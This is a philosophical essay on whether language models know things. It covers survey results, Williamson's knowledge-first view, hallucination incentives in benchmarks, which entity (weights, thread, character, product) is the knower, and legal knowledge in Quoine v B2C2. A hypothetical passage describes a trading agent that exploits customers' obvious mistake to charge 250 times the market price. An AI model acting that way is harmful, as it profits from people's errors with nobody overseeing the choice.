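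The virtue definition is even harder to test. Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing an answer to the training text that states it, then using a probe to check whether the model distinguishes reliable from unreliable text. One could also look inside the model for a difference between recalling a fact and guessing. Fierro and colleagues recommend against using the definition that treats knowledge as basic because, on its simplest reading, a model knows whatever it outputs.

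### A survey from 2024

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people. About 53 called themselves philosophers and 38 computer scientists, and most of the rest said they were neither. Respondents rated statements of the five definitions on a five-point scale and answered general questions.

| | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
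| Justified true belief | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| Knowledge as basic | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Correct prediction | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |
| Can non-humans know things? | 22% no | 7% no |
| Should we define knowledge differently for humans and non-humans? | 33% differently, 30% the same | 44% differently, 34% the same |
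| Do language models know things now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could they in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

These figures show opinion in 2024, when the models were much weaker. The groups were also small, so the difference between 34% and 31% among the 38 computer scientists is about one person. The philosophers' doubts about the models of the time are clearer, with roughly 29 saying no and 6 saying yes.

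Some of the results depend on the survey's wording. The survey stated the coherence definition without the requirement to believe everything that follows from one's beliefs, and respondents could answer the question about non-humans with animals in mind. Philosophers who rejected the definition of knowledge as basic did not necessarily reject the view of Timothy Williamson, the source of that definition. He thinks that nobody can know a falsehood, so he wouldn't say that a model knows whatever it outputs.

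Those who wanted a different definition for non-humans might consider instrumental knowledge, which L. A. Paul and Ilker Yildirim designed to fit language models. But this concept doesn't solve the problem of luck, because statistical connections that are useful in general can still produce a particular right answer by accident.

### Williamson's burglar

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson argues against all attempts to define knowledge as belief plus something else. He treats knowledge as basic and uses it to explain belief and evidence. One of his arguments is that knowledge explains some actions better than true belief does.

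A burglar spends all night ransacking a house, at great risk to himself, because he knows that there is a diamond in it. Now suppose he had only a true belief. Someone told him that the diamond was under the bed, and he inferred that it was in the house. It is in the house, but somewhere else. He looks under the bed, finds nothing, concludes that he was misinformed and leaves. So, in suitable circumstances,

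P(he searches all night | he knows) > P(he searches all night | he believes truly but doesn't know).

If we replace "knows" with "believes truly" in the explanation, we make his behaviour less probable and so explain it less well.

The same could be true of a coding agent looking for a fault in a program. If it has seen the program crash, it will keep looking after it finds that the first suspicious line is fine. If it inferred a fault only because it misread that line, it will stop when it reads the line correctly, even if there is a real fault elsewhere.

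A defender of the traditional approach can add that the belief mustn't rest on a false one, which excludes the burglar who was told about the bed. Williamson answers that a true belief that doesn't rest on a false one may still be too easily abandoned when new evidence appears. But a stubborn burglar would search all night even if his belief were true only by luck. Perhaps his persistence depends on how well his belief holds up when he finds nothing, and knowledge is just one of the things that make a belief hard to give up.

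Another objection is that only an agent's internal state can cause its behaviour, whereas truth depends on the world outside. Two coding agents in the same state will take the same next step, whether or not the program has a fault. Williamson has a good reply, which is that a long search takes more than one step. The program affects what the agent finds along the way, and those findings affect whether it continues.

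### Informants and sources of information

Gomes and Shyam use what they call knowledge-first epistemology to argue that language models can know things. They are answering Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's story of an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to predict the islanders' messages without seeing the things they write about. Bender and Koller think the octopus could never learn what the messages mean. Gomes and Shyam reply that people know about viruses and quarks through long chains of inference, without directly perceiving them either.

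Gomes and Shyam take their positive argument from Bird, who holds that evidence is knowledge that someone uses in a successful inference to further knowledge. Kepler inferred from Tycho Brahe's observations that the planets move in ellipses, and Newton inferred a law of force from Kepler's result. So Kepler's result was evidence, and therefore knowledge. Game-playing programs have likewise improved human strategy in chess and Go, and other AI systems have advanced our knowledge of how proteins fold. Gomes and Shyam conclude that these systems supplied knowledge too.

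They still define knowledge as justified true belief, the kind of definition Williamson rejects. The larger problem is that their argument may credit the wrong party with the knowledge. A botanist who counts eighty rings in a tree trunk learns how old the tree is. Her evidence is that the trunk has eighty rings, which she knows and the tree does not. Similarly, a chess player's evidence that a move is good may be that a program that hardly ever loses chose it. He can know that the program chose the move without the program knowing that the move is good.

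*What Large Language Models Know*, an essay from the University of Virginia, argues, against Gomes and Shyam, that even a model's correct outputs fall short of justified true belief. It attributes this to the models' design, which it traces to a theory of meaning that leaves out reference. This objection succeeds or fails with the octopus story. If a chain of other people's writing can connect someone to quarks, it isn't obvious why it couldn't connect a model to bridges.

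The philosopher Edward Craig approached knowledge by asking why people have the concept. According to Hannon, Craig's central idea is that the concept lets us identify reliable informants. Craig contrasts an informant, who tells us something, with a mere source of information, such as a tree, from which we have to work out the answer. A good informant is likely to be right about the question, and we must be able to recognize this. For example, a villager who knows the way is no use to us if we can't tell him from one who doesn't.

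A chatbot seems closer to an informant than the tree is, because it replies in words. But Craig thinks of informants as people who cooperate with us and can often tell what we need to find out. A model that can't do these things may be only a source of information, even though it produces sentences. In Sadi and colleagues' experiment, the helpful response to a question about an unnamed chief was to ask which chief the user meant. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in response to 33.7% of such incomplete questions, and tried to answer the rest.

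### An ability to be right or a tendency to answer?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. In Ryle's terms, it had a tendency to answer questions about birthdays but lacked the ability to answer this one correctly.

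A *hallucination* here is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. Kalai and colleagues trace some hallucinations to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Einstein's birthday appears in the training text many times, and models seldom get such facts wrong. An obscure person's birthday may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, and the model can't infer it from a pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate on such facts should be at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, we should expect wrong answers about at least 20% of birthdays. So the same training can give a model the ability to get Einstein's birthday right but only a tendency to produce dates for obscure people.

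The proof applies to models that have had only this first stage of training and are *calibrated*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, and similarly for her other forecasts. Kalai and colleagues reprint results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

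A model can be calibrated without knowing the answer. For example, if it gave every day of the year the same probability of being Kalai's birthday, it would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't know the date. Still, a calibrated model's confidence indicates, to some extent, which of its answers are likely to be right, and the model could use this to withhold the others.

Kalai and colleagues think that models guess anyway because the usual tests reward it. Most give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score (0.01) than admitting ignorance. Training on human feedback can add to the problem because, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

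Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only if their confidence is above some threshold t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If the probability of being right is c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure can then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 if it answers, so it does better to say that it doesn't know. Under the usual scoring it would expect 0.8 and should answer.

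This proposal assumes that models don't have to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues support this with the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise replies that it doesn't know. It would never hallucinate, but it would be much less useful than a chatbot. However, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that even the most advanced models still hallucinate.

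Some companies' models seem to guess much more than others'. The AA-Omniscience benchmark measures how often a model that doesn't give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining. The website Live in the Future reports rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand and the models already have successors, but differences this large would fit the view that guessing depends on how a company trains its models.

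Sadi and colleagues measured whether users could spot the guesses from the models' wording. The models used hedges such as "I think" or "might" in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, a difference too small to be much use. If we took one right and one wrong answer at random and guessed that the less certain-sounding one was wrong, tossing a coin for ties, we would be correct about 56% of the time. The experimenters had told the models to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging, and they didn't test the strongest commercial models. But by Craig's standard, the models they tested were poor informants even about facts on which they were reliable, because a user couldn't tell from the wording which facts those were.

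## Which thing knows: the model, the conversation, the product or its maker?

A train to Leeds normally leaves at 8.40, but engineering work has moved today's departure to 8.52. Three people ask about it, each using a chatbot that runs on the same language model. Ann's chatbot can't search the web, so it answers "8.40", the time in its training text. Ben's searches the railway's website and answers "8.52". Cara's can't search the web either, but she has told it that her train leaves at 8.52 today, so when she asks what time to leave home, it counts back from 8.52.

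If "the model" means the trained weights, then either it knows the right time in all three cases or it doesn't know it in any, because the weights are the same. Ann got the wrong time from them, so they don't know it in any. If something knows the time in Ben's case or Cara's, it must be something other than the weights. Assuming that machines can know things at all, the answers look like this:

| Does it know that the train leaves at 8.52? | Ann | Ben | Cara |
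|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | No | No | No |
| The conversation, or the character in it | No | Once it has searched | Yes |
| The whole product | No | It can find out | Only in this conversation, unless it saves what she said |

People often overlook these differences. The publisher SAGE warns authors that a model trained on data up to a certain year may have incomplete knowledge of a topic. *Six misconceptions about large language models* objects that this depends on the product, because the product may look things up.

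### Shanahan on the bare model

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has argued that the weights alone don't know anything. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he imagines Alice asking both Bob and BOT, a simple chatbot, which country is south of Rwanda. Both answer Burundi. Alice might naturally say that both knew, but only Bob understands that she wants to know something, and only he means to tell her. He could also check an atlas, ask an expert or argue the point with her, which BOT can't do.

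Shanahan considers the model inside BOT separately. Its job is to predict the next token, whether it is completing a sentence about the first person on the Moon with "Neil Armstrong" or a sentence about Frodo Baggins's return home with "the Shire". People care that one sentence is about the real world and the other about a story, but the model's job is the same. Shanahan concludes that knowing which word is likely to come next isn't the same as knowing a fact. Someone may know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact. He allows that a model *contains* knowledge, as an encyclopedia does.

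One could object that a model may have learned facts about the world to predict words, as Othello-GPT learned the state of the board. Shanahan replies that whatever a model's inner mechanisms are, they can't be sensitive to truth, because the model has no access to anything outside the text. His reply is more convincing for trains than for countries, because the weights can track lasting facts through the training text but not what happens on the railway this morning.

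Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether a whole system has beliefs, but that it can have beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in light of evidence from the world. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) adds that he meant to say only when the word "belief" is appropriate, not what belief really is. In his example, a person asked whether a pot is full of water goes over, looks in and reports back, which a chatbot that only exchanges text can't do. He thinks talk of belief needs fewer caveats for a system that can also see pictures, retrieve web pages or run programs, and fewer still for one that controls a robot. By this standard, talk of belief is more appropriate for Ben's chatbot than for Ann's.

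Cara's chatbot is harder to classify. It can't check the railway's website, but it can revise what it tells her if she says the train has moved again. A woman confined to bed also depends on other people to tell her about the trains, and we don't doubt that she has beliefs about them. But she has seen trains and could ask someone else if she distrusted the first report, so Shanahan can still say she is a much clearer case of a believer.

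### A new agent in every conversation

Ann's and Cara's chatbots give different times for the same train. If they are one believer, it seems to contradict itself. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation involves a separate agent, which is one way to avoid the contradiction. On this view, if you ask a model for poetry on Monday and play chess with it on Tuesday, the agent playing chess wants to win but has no interest in poetry. Likewise, Cara's agent knows the train time and Ann's doesn't, so neither agent contradicts itself.

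This reply explains instability between conversations, but a model that gives two answers to the same question within one conversation is still unstable. The reply also means that a chatbot with millions of users is millions of knowers, each of which knows from the start that Paris is the capital of France. That sounds extravagant, but it is partly a matter of how we count, since the agents share one set of weights and each adds only what appears in its own conversation.

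The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more detailed version of this idea in 2025, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He says that a system has a *quasi-belief* if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. This is much like belief*, and Chalmers agrees that such states are cheap. In a passage quoted by Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, he says that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can have them. He then asks which thing has the quasi-beliefs that a chatbot seems to have, and considers four candidates:

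- *The model.* This is an abstract function. It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently in different conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs.
- *The hardware.* A computer in New York may produce one reply and a computer in Texas the next. A single chip may also serve many conversations at once.
- *The virtual instance.* This is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. But some products switch from one model to another partway through, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.
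- *The thread.* This is a series of instances, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. Chalmers prefers this answer.

Chalmers compares a thread with a shopping cart on Amazon's website. Computers in many places keep track of the cart, but it is still a real thing you can put books in. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* uses this comparison against Jonathan Birch, who thinks that nobody is there throughout a conversation with a chatbot. Birch imagines a doctor who tells you that you will have the same doctor at every appointment because each new one will receive a full transcript of the last visit, which is clearly false. The essay replies that a new doctor has a different brain and a different past, while the next instance of a model has the same weights and only the transcript to go on.

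The outcome of this argument may not matter much for knowledge. A new doctor knows you are allergic to penicillin once she has read it in your notes, even though she isn't your old doctor. Similarly, whatever answers Cara's last question can know the time of her train because it has received her earlier message, whether or not it also answered her first question.

### What passes from one step to the next

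In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) think that both Birch and Chalmers pay too little attention to how models work. As a model processes each token, it stores lists of numbers that it can use when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, which is much smaller than the leading models, predicting the token after a 100-token passage involves 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. These links can carry more than the words themselves, including the features for upcoming rhymes that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, such as one for "rabbit" in a line that had to rhyme with "grab it".

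If the conversation moves to another computer with the same model, that computer usually recalculates the stored numbers from the transcript and gets almost exactly the same result. A different model can't use the old numbers and has to compute its own. If the switch came after "His hunger", the new model might plan to end the line with "habit" instead of "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that changing the model creates a new mind, so they prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

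These views agree about Cara's train, because she typed the time and any model can read it. They disagree about facts that a model has worked out but not yet written down. Suppose the first model has worked out that Cara will miss her connection, but the product switches models before the first one can tell her. Chalmers can say that a single thread knew this and then forgot it, while on Beckmann and Butlin's view the first model's mind knew it and a different mind, which never knew it, took over.

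Congdon objects that the pieces could be even smaller. He expects that switching between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet at every token would still produce a coherent reply, and he proposes that each token comes from its own combination of context and weights. But by the definition of a thread that he quotes, all those tokens would belong to one thread, since each instance inherits the conversation from the last. His example is a bigger problem for Beckmann and Butlin, who would have to count a new mind at every token.

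### The character

If you ask a chatbot to play a doctor in 1850, it may say it has never heard of penicillin. If you then end the game and ask what penicillin is for, it will tell you. It seems natural to say the character doesn't know about penicillin but whatever is playing the character does. So the conversation and the character in it can know different things.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds apply this idea to chatbots in general. They suggest treating the helpful assistant as another role, so that we can say what the character knows and wants without ascribing human characteristics to the model. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), Keeling and Street argue that it is plausible that characters have minds of their own, against Birch's view that users only imagine them.

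Characters can change easily, which is one reason not to identify the knower with a character. Congdon notes that a single prompt can turn the assistant into a villain with the opposite quasi-beliefs. But recent experiments suggest that some characters are fairly stable. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the models' activations. In Google's Gemma, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. In all three models, the main dimension ran from roles similar to the usual assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon.

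They also report a finding by Lampinen and colleagues that a pattern of activations marking claims as true or false can depend on the character the model is playing. An actor who plays a flat-earther still believes that the earth is round. If the finding holds up, a model playing a flat-earther may have no such belief in the background, only weights from which it can recover the right answer when it stops playing the role. A probe for truth would then detect what the character believes, and we would have to repeat the test for other characters.

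Beckmann and Butlin think that a mind might be a character within one conversation, or a character wherever a given model plays it. On the second option, the same assistant talks to Ann and to Cara, so it would both know and not know that the train leaves at 8.52. Chalmers compares chatbots with the television series *Severance*, in which employees have one set of memories at work and another at home. We could say that such an employee knows something at work but not at home, and that the assistant knows the time with Cara but not with Ann. But we would then be attributing knowledge separately within each conversation again.

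### Otto's notebook

The product is a larger candidate than the model or the conversation. It includes the model, the software around it, its search tools and any notes it has saved. Similarly, according to the systems reply to Searle, the whole room understands Chinese, not the man in it. We still need a way to decide what belongs to the whole.

Andy Clark and Chalmers proposed one in their 1998 paper "The Extended Mind". Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember. He looks up the museum in his notebook, reads that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she searched her memory. The notebook counts as part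 of his mind because

- he always has it with him and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant,
- he can get at the information easily, and
- he trusts it automatically.

They also mention that Otto endorsed the information when he wrote it down, but they are less sure that this is necessary.

Suppose Cara's chatbot saves "Cara's train leaves at 8.52 on Tuesday" to a memory file, and the software adds this file to every prompt. The file is always there, the model can read it without any extra step, and it will normally rely on what it finds. So the file passes the test about as well as Otto's notebook, and the product can be said to believe that the train leaves at 8.52, even between conversations. If the software adds a note only when a search of the file finds it, the case for belief is weaker, because the product will sometimes answer without the note.

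Ben's search engine does worse, because a chatbot often answers without searching and shouldn't automatically trust what a web page says. Before searching, it can find out when the train leaves, but it doesn't yet believe anything about today's train.

Critics of Clark and Chalmers worry that their view includes too much in the mind. If a notebook can be part of Otto's mind, perhaps a scholar who lives next to a library knows everything in it. Clark answered in a later essay that neither a book in his home library nor Google on his phone would count, because he doesn't automatically trust what he finds there. This works for careful people, but it has an odd result for machines. A badly designed chatbot that accepted every web page as true would pass the test of trust, while a well-designed one that compared several sources would fail.

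The oddity is less serious if the test is only about belief. The gullible chatbot may believe everything on the web, but many of those beliefs will be false, and it will often hold the true ones by luck. The careful chatbot may come to know more even though it believes less. Clark and Chalmers were writing about belief, so even an entry in Otto's notebook needs to meet some further condition, such as reliability, before Otto knows what it says.

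### Whose knowledge counts in court?

Philosophers can leave open whether the knower is a conversation thread or a product, but a court often has to identify the knower because its decision may depend on what a particular party knew. That party has to be a person or an organization that can own property and pay damages. The leading example involving programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

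Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that set its own prices. A fault in Quoine's systems left the market almost without orders. The exchange's software then automatically bought ether for some customers from B2C2's program at the only price available, about 10 bitcoins each. That was 250 times the market rate of about 0.04, a multiple the Asia Law Network also reports. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

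Quoine's defence relied on the doctrine of *unilateral mistake*. Roughly, a court may refuse to enforce a contract if one side was seriously mistaken about its terms and the other side knew this. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, the trial court accepted that the customers honestly believed the exchange had safeguards against such trades. The difficult question was whether B2C2 knew of their mistake, because no one at B2C2 was involved when the programs made the contracts.

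The courts looked to the person who had written B2C2's program. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that his knowledge mattered because an algorithm is bound by the limits its programmer sets. Such a program always does the same thing in the same circumstances, so it makes sense to look for knowledge in the person who decided what it would do. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* sets out the test, which was whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of this. The Court of Appeal considered what he knew at any time from writing the program until the contracts were made.

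B2C2's programmer had put in the price of 10 bitcoins as a precaution in case the program lost its usual information about the market. The courts found that he didn't have the guilty knowledge Quoine needed to prove. Four of the five judges on appeal decided for B2C2. The fifth, Jonathan Mance, thought the court should ask how a reasonable trader would have reacted on learning of the trades, and he believed such a trader would have seen the mistake at once.

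Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that the question was about *deterministic* algorithms. The majority's reasoning is much weaker for a system that learns. Suppose B2C2 had used a language agent, told it to make as much money as it safely could, and let it read the exchange's public notices. The agent reads that Quoine's systems have failed, works out that some customers will have to buy at any price, and raises its price to 10 bitcoins. Nobody at B2C2 chose that price or foresaw the situation, so nothing the programmer knew would help Quoine. Yet a human trader who had reasoned the same way would have known exactly what he was doing, and the court might have set the contracts aside.

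It is also harder to say who the programmer is. One company may train the model, a second build the agent and a third write the instructions, and none of them may know what the agent has read. Mance's approach avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to have known of the mistake at the time. But it depends on what a sensible person would have realized rather than on what B2C2 knew.

### What a company knows

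Another approach ascribes the knowledge to the company. American courts usually hold that a corporation knows what its employees learn in the course of their work, and some have combined what several employees knew separately. Neither rule covers information that was only ever in a computer. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has argued for a functional account, on which a corporation knows something if the information plays the sort of role in its activities that knowledge plays in a person's. In "The Extended Corporate Mind" (2020), he applies Clark and Chalmers's idea to companies that use algorithms. He argues that the law must sometimes treat a company as knowing what is on its servers, because companies could otherwise escape liability by replacing employees with software.

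On this account, the railway company knows that the Leeds train leaves at 8.52 if its signs, app and ticket machines all rely on that time, even if no employee has it in mind. Similarly, B2C2 would know about the customers' mistake if its agent had identified the mistake and set its price accordingly. The library objection arises again here, because a large company stores far more than it uses. Diamantis can answer it as Clark does. An old backup that nothing in the company consults plays no role in what the company does, so the company doesn't know what is in it.

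This account puts responsibility on someone who can prevent the harm, which gives lawyers a reason to accept it that epistemologists don't share. A court could therefore adopt it without deciding whether companies really know things, much as Dennett's chess player can ascribe beliefs to a computer in order to beat it. The account also seems a better fit for the company that uses a system than for the one that made the model. The firm that trained Cara's chatbot may have her message on its servers, but if only her conversation draws on it, the time of her train doesn't affect what the firm does.

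In July 2025, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, published a discussion paper on AI and the law. The paper was meant to prompt debate and didn't recommend any reforms. One concern is that an AI system may cause harm for which no person is liable, partly because many crimes and civil claims require proof that someone knew or intended something. The paper also raises the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, which companies already have. If Parliament did this, it would have to decide which thing was the legal person. A model's weights can exist in thousands of copies, a conversation may last ten minutes, and a product may run on a different model next month.
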